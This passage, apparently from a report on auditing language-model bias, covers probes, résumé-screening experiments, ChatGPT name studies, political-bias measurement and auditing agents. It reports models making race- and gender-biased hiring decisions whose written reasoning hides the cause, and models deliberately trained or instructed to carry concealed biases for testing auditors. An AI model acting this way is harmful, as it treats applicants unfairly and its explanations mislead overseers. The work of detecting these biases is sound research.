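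In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked this for gender and occupation on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, models that are now several years old. They used three tests of the usual kind, which they call "trick tests". One gave the model sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and measured whether it identified the right person more confidently when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The other two gave it an occupation followed by the word "is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words.

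For comparison, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, 20 mostly male and 20 mostly female. The researchers counted pronouns to see whether each text was about a man or a woman.

They scored bias in three ways. For each occupation, let d be the share of texts about men minus the share about women. "Neutrality" is the average size of d, ignoring its sign. "Skew" is the average of d, and "stereotype" is the average after reversing the sign for mostly female occupations. If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and follows the stereotype for every other job, neutrality and stereotype are both 1 but skew is 0. If it makes everyone a woman, neutrality is still 1, skew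 is −1 and stereotype is 0.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests. The three writing tasks, each scored in three ways, gave nine results. The same model was the least biased in two of them, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random.

In a later version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by taking all three short-test scores from the "occupation is" prompt. They ranked the seven models by each score and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The nine correlations between the short test and the writing tasks ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The rankings from the different writing tasks hardly agreed either. With GPT-4 and Mixtral added, the average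 correlations were 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises.

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The count of correct picks also has a weakness, because Lum and colleagues treated the lowest score as the least biased even when it was negative. A model that wrote almost entirely about women would have ranked as the least biased on skew. They conclude only that nobody has yet shown the standard tests to be reliable stand-ins for bias in use. They don't offer their own tasks as a replacement, and say that a teacher worried about gender in classroom examples should test the model on the examples that teacher intends to create.

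### When two probes should agree

Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework, EcoLevels, for predicting which probes will agree. They borrow from psychology the principle that a measure predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. In one study they cite, people's automatic reactions to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a case of hair discrimination at work better than their general attitudes towards Black people did.

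An auditor using EcoLevels first considers how closely a probe resembles the task of interest, which psychologists call ecological validity. A probe's validity depends on the question being asked. For example, the sentence about the physician and the secretary is a good test of how a model interprets pronouns but a poor test of how it screens applicants.

The auditor then considers how abstract the probe is. *Association* probes measure links between words, for example by having a model pair names with occupations. *Task-dependent decision* probes set an artificial problem with a definite answer, such as guessing which of two pupils is bad at maths. *Naturalistic output* probes imitate what users request, such as a cover letter. Of the 24 gender probes that Morehouse and colleagues classified, 12 measured associations and only 7 were naturalistic.

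They predict that probes of the same bias will agree more within a level than between levels, because developers' efforts to reduce bias should affect similar probes in similar ways. Combining this with ecological validity gives rough expectations for particular pairs:

| Pair of probes | Expected agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing names with occupations; choosing pronouns for occupations | Fairly high | Both measure associations with the same jobs |
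| Pairing names with occupations; scoring résumés | Low | The level and the task both differ |
| Writing bedtime stories; writing user profiles | Moderate | The level is the same but the task differs |
| Scoring résumés for one employer; scoring them for another | High | The level and the task are both the same |

The results for stories and profiles weaken the case for the prediction in the third row. Both tasks are naturalistic, yet the correlation between them was 0.04, no higher than the average of 0.12 between the short test and the writing tasks. Lum and colleagues didn't test the prediction directly, because they compared rankings of several models and the prediction concerns different probes of one model. But their results suggest that sharing a level is not enough for two probes to agree, and that an auditor should look for a probe of the same task.

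Morehouse and colleagues make three other predictions. Results from association probes should match the real shares of men and women in each occupation most closely, since developers have less reason to train those associations away. Results should differ more between models in areas that developers try hard to correct, because each company makes those corrections differently. Biases should also be weaker for prominent categories such as race and gender, and in sensitive areas such as hiring, than for traits that get less attention, such as weight, age or disability. If so, an employer who finds no gender bias in a model's shortlists has little reason to assume that the model treats older applicants fairly.

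### Adding a real employer to the prompt

A few realistic details can change even the result in the last row of the table, which looks safe. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, under names that signalled race and gender, and had them decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a short, simple prompt, all four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less, as earlier studies would have suggested.

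Karvonen and Marks then named Meta as the employer and added a location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The gap rose in all four models, from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some individual combinations reached 15 points. Whenever the added context produced a gap, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, including when the employer was General Motors or Palantir.

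The effect of one detail depended on the others. The gap in the Meta setting disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it, so the cause remains unknown.

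An employer would not have noticed the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one setting, changing the applicant's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

Some of the increase may reflect how many applicants a model accepts. If a model accepts 98% of applicants, with equal numbers in two groups, the gap can't exceed 4 points, because neither group's rate can go above 100%. Telling the model to be selective puts more applicants near the cut-off, where a name can change the decision. Auditors should therefore report acceptance rates along with gaps, though the gap would be just as real for an employer who gives that instruction.

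The prompts were also only somewhat realistic. Most had no detailed job description, and the figures don't measure how Meta hires. More realism also doesn't always mean more bias. Morehouse and colleagues compared two conflicting findings, and it was the more realistic résumé test that found little or no gender bias. Karvonen and Marks show that a reassuring result from a bare prompt may not hold once the prompt includes details that an employer would naturally add.

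Karvonen and Marks also found a correction that still worked when realistic context was added. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they measured how those numbers differed on average between inputs signalling Black and White people, and between inputs signalling men and women. While the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint of each difference. Although they had calculated the differences from short artificial prompts, the correction reduced gaps on real résumés with the added context to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. However, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

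### The user's name in ChatGPT

A company that runs a chatbot can study real prompts instead of inventing realistic ones. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's records to study whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

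The researchers took the first message of real conversations and generated new responses to it under male and female names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which response belonged to which name, because when they did, it labelled nearly every difference a stereotype.

Responses also vary by chance, so the study needed something like the same-name control. One user had asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean education or engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse happens. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which in this case gives zero.

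In random chats, this net rate was below 0.1% for each of the six models tested. But it varied widely by task and was highest for open-ended writing. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was above 2%, at least 20 times its rate in random chats. The other five models stayed below 1% in every task. The study found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race.

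The gender results are the most reliable. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. The method also measures only differences caused by the name. People from different groups write differently and ask about different things, and Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can produce gaps in the opposite direction to names. Replaying only the first message misses anything that builds up over a long conversation, because a user's later messages depend on the earlier responses.

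### Political questionnaires, essays and real traffic

The choice of prompts can greatly affect measurements of political bias. Many studies give a model a questionnaire such as the Political Compass test, which uses multiple-choice questions to place people on a political spectrum. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) point out that such questions are not much like what users ask, and cite evidence that models often express different views when they can answer freely. A questionnaire may force a model to take a position that it would not take in an essay.

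To build a more realistic test, Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations. About 32,100 were in English and concerned political issues, and 8,700 of those asked for help with writing. The researchers drew 212 issues and 3,916 templates from these messages, keeping the users' spelling, as in "write me a poeem about". Combining every issue with every template, in neutral, positive and negative versions, produced 2.49 million prompts.

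They tested eight models on a reduced set, with five responses to each prompt, and had another model classify each response's position. When the prompt was neutral, each model took the same position in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. A consistent position can still be neutral. GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 180 issues, but it was neutral on 69 of those and one-sided on 111, or 52% of all the issues. Some one-sidedness is desirable, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters.

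OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. In a separate test, OpenAI gave its models about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five political slants each. A model scored each response from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting opinions as the responding model's own or covering only one side. Among OpenAI's models, o3 had the highest average score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect.

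The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. An essay that only criticises domestic violence counts as one-sided in *IssueBench*, but few people would call it politically biased. *IssueBench* also gives every issue equal weight, while OpenAI's estimate includes requests for recipes and code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to "the rarity of politically slanted queries".

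The rate of bias among political responses therefore depends on what fraction of all responses are political. About 1.8% of the public conversations that Röttger and colleagues used (32,100 of 1.77 million) were political. If the same were true of ChatGPT, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could be as high as about 0.6% among political ones. If only 0.1% of responses were political, it could be as high as 10%. Readers would also need to know what counted as a sign of bias, since even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The overall rate helps estimate how often users encounter biased responses, but someone who wants to use ChatGPT to write about politics needs the rate for political requests.

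### What companies can see that outsiders cannot

Outsiders can't calculate either of OpenAI's rates because they don't know what people ask ChatGPT, how often they ask it or what the system remembers about them. Public collections of conversations are useful but unrepresentative, because some come from people who chose to share their chats and others from people who used a free website run by researchers. Röttger and colleagues had to discard 94 groups of near-identical messages as spam, out of the 396 groups they had identified.

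Access to the product can matter as much as access to the prompts. Users can give ChatGPT their names through its memory or by writing custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o-mini. The tasks ranked in much the same order either way, but rates of harmful stereotypes were roughly twice as high with memory. Outsiders can reproduce the custom instructions through OpenAI's developer interface, using wording that OpenAI published, but they can't fully reproduce the memory feature. An outside auditor who followed the published method would find a similar ranking of tasks, but probably only about half the rate of harmful stereotypes that occurs with memory.

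Companies can also compare unreleased versions of a model. Across four models and a selection of tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were 3 to 12 times as common before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred responses. An outsider testing only the finished product could not have learned that this stage reduces the bias.

These advantages come with a conflict of interest, because the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish it. The company has a good privacy reason not to release users' messages, but outsiders then have to take the result on trust. In the names study, the researchers partly made up for this by comparing the automatic ratings with human ones on public conversations, so outsiders can at least check the automatic ratings. Even OpenAI, which can see what ChatGPT wrote for Jennifer, can't see what happened afterwards, such as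 whether an employer interviewed her.

### Weighting a test by actual use

Someone who knows how people use a model can adjust a test to match. Suppose an auditor measures how much more often men than women get a good result from a model in three uses. The gap is 0 percentage points for general questions, 1 point for cover letters and 8 points for shortlisting applicants. Counting the uses equally gives an average of 3 points. But if general questions make up 90% of requests, cover letters 9% and shortlisting 1%, the average is

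0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.17 points

or about 0.2. The model hasn't changed, but the average is now less than a tenth as large. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model treats people across all its requests, while the average of 3 points describes a world in which shortlisting is as common as everything else.

The average gap is small, but the gap in shortlisting is still a serious problem. Of a million requests, half of them concerning women, 10,000 are job applications for the model to shortlist from, 5,000 of them from women. With a gap of 8 points, those women lose 400 good results. The 45,000 women who need cover letters lose 450. Shortlisting therefore accounts for 1% of requests but 47% of the harm, even when every lost result counts equally. Losing an interview usually matters more than getting a slightly worse letter.

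Usage also changes. If shortlisting grew from 1% to 5% of requests and general questions fell by the same amount, the average would rise from 0.17 to 0.49 points without any change in the model. An auditor who had published only the average would have to start again, but anyone could update a report that listed the gap for each use. An employer that uses the model only to shortlist applicants doesn't need the average, because the 8-point gap for shortlisting applies to all of its requests.

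Publishing only the 8-point gap would also mislead people, since most users never encounter it. The largest of many gaps is also likely to be an overestimate, as it was for the employers that Kline and colleagues studied. The auditor should therefore report how many uses the audit covered and retest the largest gap with new cases.

Getting both figures affects how the auditor samples requests. If 10,000 test requests follow actual use, only 100 of them will involve shortlisting, 50 for each gender. If about half of applicants succeed, the margin of error on the gap between genders is about 20 points, so the auditor would probably miss a gap of 8 points. Dividing the requests equally among the three uses reduces that margin to about 3.4 points. The auditor can then calculate the overall average by weighting each use's result by its share of actual requests, although the average's standard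 error rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 points because fewer test requests come from the most common use. Eloundou and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting both 100,000 random prompts and up to 20,000 more for each task.

Weighting can't correct a test that misrepresents how people use the model. If the auditor measured the shortlisting gap with a bare prompt, but employers add a company description and tell the model to be selective, the true gap might be 2 points or 11. The test will also miss some uses. The study of names sorted requests into 66 tasks, but these covered only about 30% of real prompts, so even perfect weights for those tasks would leave out the other 70%. That is another reason to include a random sample of everything people ask.

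## From a few suspicious cases to a large test

Even a perfectly representative sample of requests reveals a bias only if the auditor varies the right attribute. Someone first has to suspect that a model reacts to, for example, religion or clumsy English. Ideas about what to test come from users, crowds of paid reviewers and, increasingly, other language models. All of these sources miss some biases, and many of the differences they find shrink or vanish in a larger test.

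### Where suspicions come from

Jen Horsburgh discovered a difference because she thought to run her résumé again under a man's name. Most people see only their own result, so no applicant can notice that a lender's model approves another group 4 points more often. But users also use models in ways that no auditor thought to test. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary users found harms that audits had missed.

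Alexander and colleagues searched for suspicious cases instead of waiting for complaints. They took everyday activities from an official survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each one into a choice between two reasonable actions. The model then made that choice while playing 20 fictional characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. For example, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other groups did. When the groups did not differ enough, the software could write a new scenario and try again, up to three times. The search produced 506 cases from 804 combinations of an activity with one of the three traits.

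Because the search kept only its successes, it can't show how common such differences are. Four attempts at the 5% level, with no correction, would give a false alarm for up to 19% of the combinations, or about 150 cases, so luck can't explain most of the 506 cases found. When the researchers reran 306 cases on two other models, the groups' choices fell in the same order in 93% and 94% of cases. But the reruns used the same characters, and a language model had given them personalities and preferences as well as a race or gender. Because the characters were not matched pairs, some of the differences may come from those descriptions.

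The researchers then showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. Across 8,010 choices, people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But their combined choices placed 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

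Crowds tend to overlook stereotypes they believe. In one case, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. That case ranked 276th of 306, and one participant called the behaviour "believable". Participants gave gender identity cases the lowest priority overall. The size of the difference influenced their choices only for political ideology, so an auditor who followed the crowd's ranking could easily have neglected some of the largest differences.

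Language models can generate suspicions much faster than people can. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, describe software that writes each question in several versions, for example as a man and as a woman. The model under test answers every version three times, and another model compares the answers. It scores from 1 to 5 how biased they are, how relevant the difference is to the question and how openly the answers acknowledge it. It also scores from 0 to 1 whether the difference comes from a refusal to answer. The software combines these scores into one:

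fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgment/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

It keeps the questions with the highest fitness, writes variations on them, and also explores new topics. The formula gives less weight to relevant differences because good health advice, for instance, may need to differ between men and women. In one question it produced, a co-founder asked for an email proposing how to divide a company among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the co-founder when he was a man and an equal split when she was a woman.

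Three answers per version reduce the influence of chance but don't remove it. Suppose a model proposes the larger share half the time, whatever the founder's gender. The chance that it does so in all three answers to the man and in none to the woman is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Among 1,000 such questions, about 16 would show this contrast by chance. The software would keep those questions because they scored well and would write more like them. GPT-5-mini both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so it could also miss the same stereotype at both stages.

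### From 30 applications to matched pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that identifies possible biases and tests for them statistically without human help. They ran it on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software engineering job, approving loans and admitting students to a university.

The system first sorts the applications into ten groups with similar content and takes three from each group. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 and lists attributes that might sway a biased person, such as gender or a formal writing style. The system doesn't show o3 any decisions by the model under test, so chance patterns in those decisions can't influence the list. But the system tests only the attributes that o3 lists or that someone adds by hand.

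GPT-4.1-mini then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. To test gender, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and "he" to "she". Many attributes are harder to isolate. When the model added jobs from twenty years earlier to make applicants look older, it also gave them more experience. When it replaced a community college with Harvard, it often upgraded the degree too.

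To catch such errors, GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs for each attribute on a five-point scale, and the system drops the attribute unless at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5. This filter removed 42% of the attributes overall and 65% of those in hiring. The removals prevent false conclusions but leave gaps in the audit. For example, the system discarded that test of age, so its results can't show that the models ignore an applicant's age. Some odd pairs still got through, including a loan application from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

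The system looks only for biases that a model's explanations do not reveal. It therefore drops an attribute if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, or in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

| Task | Applications | Attributes proposed | After removing duplicates | After the filter for flawed pairs | Findings across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
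| Hiring | 1,336 | 260 | 257 | 90 | 23 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 256 | 191 | 152 | 18 |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 131 | 108 | 79 | 11 |

Each finding in the last column is one attribute that significantly affected one model in one task.

### McNemar's test

The model decides once on each version of an application. In most pairs it makes the same decision twice, and those pairs give no information about which version it prefers. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which the decision flips. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, and c the number in which it accepts only the second. If the attribute has no effect, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about √(b + c). McNemar's test divides one by the other:

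z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The gap in acceptance rates is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of pairs, including those in which nothing changed.

The 3.7-point gap in favour of minority religions, for example, came from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on 2,500 loan applications and had a p-value of about 9 in ten million. Counts that fit these figures can be reconstructed from the gap and the p-value: about 224 flips in favour of the minority religion and 131 in favour of the majority religion. They give a gap of 93/2,500, or 3.7 points, and z = 93/√355, or 4.9.

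The reconstruction shows that an auditor can learn little from a single pair, even when the bias is real. About 86% of the pairs would show no difference. A flipped pair picked at random would point the wrong way 37% of the time (131 of 355), and the majority of three flipped pairs would do so about 31% of the time. The auditor would need about 37 flipped pairs, and so about 260 pairs in all, for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

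Any of those flipped pairs can look like convincing evidence of bias. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, the model treats an applicant's debts as a decisive problem under one religion and a minor one under the other, although the finances are identical. If the reconstruction is right, someone arguing that the model discriminates against minority religions could choose from about 131 such pairs.

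### When to stop testing

Testing every attribute on every application would be expensive, so the system starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. Each time the results are checked, there is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor checks an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

The system's rule for stopping on success, which the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming devised for clinical trials, requires much stronger evidence early in the test than at the end. The z value needed at any stage is the final value divided by the square root of the share of applications used so far. The final value depends on the Bonferroni correction. For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 84 attributes reached the testing stage, so each had to meet a threshold of 5%/84, or about 0.06%, which corresponds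 to a z of 3.43. The rule would require a z of 3.43/√0.08, or 12.1, after the first 200 of 2,500 applications, and 4.9 halfway through.

The system also stops testing attributes that are unlikely to show a significant effect. Once an attribute has produced at least 25 flips, the system simulates the rest of the test many times, assuming that the effect seen so far continues. It drops the attribute if fewer than 1% of the simulations end in a significant result. For example, one model accepted 27.5% of résumés that listed the applicant's pronouns and 29.1% of the same résumés without them. The system stopped that test because a gap of 1.6 points had almost no chance of reaching the threshold. Stopping early saved money, but it didn't show that the model ignores pronouns.

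Together, the two rules cut the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. That comes to about $97 per finding.

### What the system found and what it left out

The system used 766 to 2,500 applications to test each attribute it reported. It produced 52 findings, with gaps of 1.5 to 6.0 points and an average of 3.4. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured a minority group. The system also found preferences that researchers had not been looking for. Three models approved more loans when the application was in better English, and two of them also preferred a formal tone.

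The 52 findings are less varied than they seem, because the system often tested the same attribute in several ways. GPT-4.1's six hiring findings, for example, came from three tests of gender and three of race. The hiring results also come from one job description. Since *Automating inequality?* found opposite gender gaps in male- and female-dominated occupations, a preference for female software engineers is weak evidence of how the same models would treat nurses or truck drivers.

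A short list of findings doesn't mean a model is fair, either. Grok 4.1 Fast had no findings in admissions, mainly because its explanations discuss applicants' backgrounds so openly that the system dropped 87% of the attributes before testing them. In a follow-up test of hiring, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, far more than any of the 52 reported gaps. The system left this effect out because 79% of the model's explanations cited English.

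Of the 52 findings, 17 (33%) have a published 95% confidence interval that includes zero, even though the findings passed a much stricter test. This is mainly because the intervals come from the Agresti-Caffo formula, which treats the two versions of each application as if they came from separate groups of applicants. The formula therefore counts differences between strong and weak applications as noise, while McNemar's test removes them by comparing each application with itself. For the religion gap, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation from the reconstructed counts gives about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The 17 intervals are therefore weak evidence of false alarms, but they make the sizes of the biases look less certain than they are.

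Missed biases are a bigger concern. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the smallest gap they can reliably detect with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs is about 4 to 5 points, assuming that 20% of decisions flip. The average gap they found is smaller, so they probably missed many other biases of similar size. In five runs of the loan test on one model, they found a gender bias every time but a preference for minority applicants only twice.

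They also tested the system by secretly instructing a model to favour or reject applicants with a certain attribute. The system found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because it wrongly concluded that the model had cited the attribute in its reasoning. But the instructions were to "always" approve or reject such applicants, so this test shows little about whether the system can find a gap of 3 points.

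An auditor would be wrong to treat attributes missing from the list as having no effect. In a further experiment, the researchers had the software write new edits three times for nine attributes and tested each set on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The four attributes reported as biases in earlier runs had an average effect of 1.6 points, and the five unreported attributes averaged 2.0 points. The comparison between the two groups is loose, because some of the earlier reports concerned other models, and some of the unreported attributes, such as willingness to relocate, are reasonable grounds for an interview.

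### Why the first cases can't confirm a suspicion

Suppose a model picks at random which application to accept from each of ten pairs, and the applications in each pair differ in many ways. An auditor then looks for something that the accepted applications have in common. For any one attribute that differs within every pair, the chance that at least nine of the ten decisions favour the same side is about 2%. If the auditor checks 50 unrelated attributes of this kind, the chance of finding at least one such pattern is about 66%.

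If the auditor then tests that attribute on the same ten pairs, the pattern will look just as convincing, because the auditor chose the attribute to fit them. On ten new pairs, the pattern has about a 1% chance of repeating in the same direction. The auditor should set aside some cases before looking for patterns, or collect new ones afterwards, and use only those to confirm the pattern. If the original cases were included, some of the luck that produced the pattern would count as evidence for it.

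New cases also give a better estimate of how large a bias is, because first estimates tend to be too high. Suppose the true gap is 2 points and the standard error is 0.75. To reach a z of 3.43, the observed gap must be at least 2.6 points. This happens about 22% of the time, and observed gaps that large average 3.0 points, 50% more than the true gap.

Planning the confirmation around an exaggerated estimate makes it too small. For a single attribute at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

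n = 7.84 × (share of pairs that flip) / gap²

When 14.2% of pairs flip, as in the reconstructed loan example, an auditor needs about 1,240 pairs to detect a gap of 3 points. A test of that size has only a 46% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. Detecting the smaller gap as reliably would take about 2,800 pairs, and with fewer the auditor could easily dismiss a real bias as a false alarm.

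In the system that Arcuschin and colleagues built, o3 proposes attributes without seeing any decisions, so they aren't chosen to fit the results. But the system estimates each gap from the same decisions that made the gap significant, so many of its estimates are probably somewhat too large. It also stops testing an attribute early when the first results are unusually strong, which adds to the overestimate. Rerunning only the reported attributes on fresh applications would give more accurate figures with a fraction of the original computation.

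Testing a flawed edit on new applications can't correct it, because the same flaw will affect them too. In the test that found QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers, some edits gave the applicant experience in bilingual education as well as the language skill. To find out what the models were reacting to, the researchers tested four other models with French, German and Mandarin as well as Spanish, using 200 pairs for each model and language. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had average effects close to zero. Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. The models may therefore be reacting to the ethnic background that Spanish suggests, although none of these results was significant after correction.

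### Three findings that disappeared

A study of fact-checking shows how convincing an early result can be. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked whether training makes language models more doubtful of people with lower-status jobs. They gave models real political claims of known accuracy, presented as posts by people with different jobs, such as a line cook or a company vice-president, and measured the probability that the model would call each claim false. They compared each model's first version, which had only learned to predict text, with the version its developers had trained further to act as an assistant.

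Three of their early findings failed further testing. For the first, they reasoned that because training had made a small model about 2.5 times better at separating true claims from false ones, any existing gap between jobs should have grown by the same factor. They subtracted this expected gap from the final one. The published figures imply that the model was about 1.5 points less suspicious of people with lower-status jobs before training and about 1.1 points less suspicious afterwards, so training had barely changed the gap. But because the expected gap was 3.9 points, the result looked like a 2.8-point increase in suspicion of these people. On new claims, the unadjusted change in the gap was close to zero. The same calculation had also suggested that training removed a bias about where people were born, but that bias had grown.

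AlDahoul and Zaki also found that training changes a model's reactions to details that have nothing to do with truth. An emoji showing the poster's favourite colour shifted one model's judgements by up to 1.2 points, about as much as the poster's job did. Without that comparison, the effect of the job would have looked like a meaningful bias. They now count a change only if it is clearly larger than the changes for colours, star signs, seasons and pets.

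The remaining false leads came from models that couldn't do the task. Five of the 11 models tested failed a basic check. Some could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and one gave almost no probability to the words "true" and "false". All of these failures produced plausible-looking effects. The checks also help to interpret a finding of no bias. For example, a model that ignores a poster's record of false claims may also ignore the poster's job, so finding no effect of the job would be weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

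One finding held up on retesting, although the effect shrank at first. Of three OLMo 2 sizes tested, only the 32B model showed a change in the simple comparison. Training made it more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs by about 1.7 points on the first 1,000 claims, 1.3 points on 792 new claims and 0.9 points in a third run that reused the claims with new profiles. A decline like this is expected after choosing the largest of several results, but the intervals overlap widely, so the estimates could also have differed by chance.

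AlDahoul and Zaki then ran a stricter test, changing only the job on each profile. They ran an exploratory test on 400 claims, wrote down their predictions, and then ran a confirmatory test on 400 new claims. The change was 0.7 points in the first test and 0.9 points in the second. First estimates are too high on average, but any particular one may be too low.

Even a confirmed bias may not extend to other models. AlDahoul and Zaki found the increase in suspicion in two models trained with closely related methods, but in none of seven commercial models. Of those seven, only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap after correction for the number of models tested, and it was slightly more trusting of people with lower-status jobs. GPT-4o's result was barely significant when they had tested six models, but narrowly missed significance when a seventh made the correction stricter.

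### Testing an auditing agent on a known bias

Some developers and researchers now use auditing agents, which are language models that question another model, form suspicions and test them. To check whether an agent works, researchers need models whose biases they already know. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to each have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients or giving Asian patients low doses.

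Wang and colleagues wanted models that showed a bias mainly with the intended patients, because a bias that appeared in every answer would be too easy to find. For the age and race biases, a model had to choose the biased answer in at least 60% of questions about those patients and in no more than 30% of questions about other patients. For the arthritis bias, the thresholds were 75% and 5%. Only 163 of the 603 models they trained met these standards.

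The agent starts with ten of the model's answers. Three show the bias, two are to similar questions with the patient's age, race or gender changed, and five are to ordinary medical questions. Wang and colleagues chose the examples so that the model was right about equally often in each set, which is possible because the biased answer is sometimes also the correct one. Otherwise, the agent could have found the bias by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. The agent can then ask the model up to 15 questions before describing any bias it has found, and another model grades the description from 1 to 5.

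The agent did best on race and worst on age. The main reason seems to be that the models mentioned racial bias most often and age bias least often. When they gave a biased answer, their reasoning explicitly used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. An agent that mostly finds biases in a model's explanations will do worst with the biases that models don't mention, which are the ones Arcuschin and colleagues set out to detect.

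The agent also stopped early. Without extra tools, it used an average of 3.4 of its 15 questions. It asked more when looking for the age bias, but still found that bias least often. In one audit, it received an altered answer that mentioned lithium, a bipolar disorder drug that the patient was not taking. It then used all its questions testing whether the model was biased towards prescribing lithium, and never tested the patient's age.

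The results probably overstate how well such an agent would do in practice. The agent always started with three questions about the relevant patients, but if one question in 20 concerned those patients, a random set of ten would include three or more such questions only about 1% of the time. All 163 models also had a planted bias, so the test can't show how often the agent would report bias in an unbiased model.

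An agent with 15 questions can't confirm most of its suspicions, even when they are correct. The weakest age bias that Wang and colleagues accepted was a rate of 60% for young patients against 30% for older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agent would need about 80 questions, 40 for each age group, which is more than five times its allowance.

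## What evidence from inside the model adds

An auditor who can't ask enough questions may be able to examine the model's internal calculations instead. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers, often several dozen. When a company publishes a model's weights (the fixed numbers that govern these calculations), anyone can record and alter the activations.

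### Finding a direction and changing it

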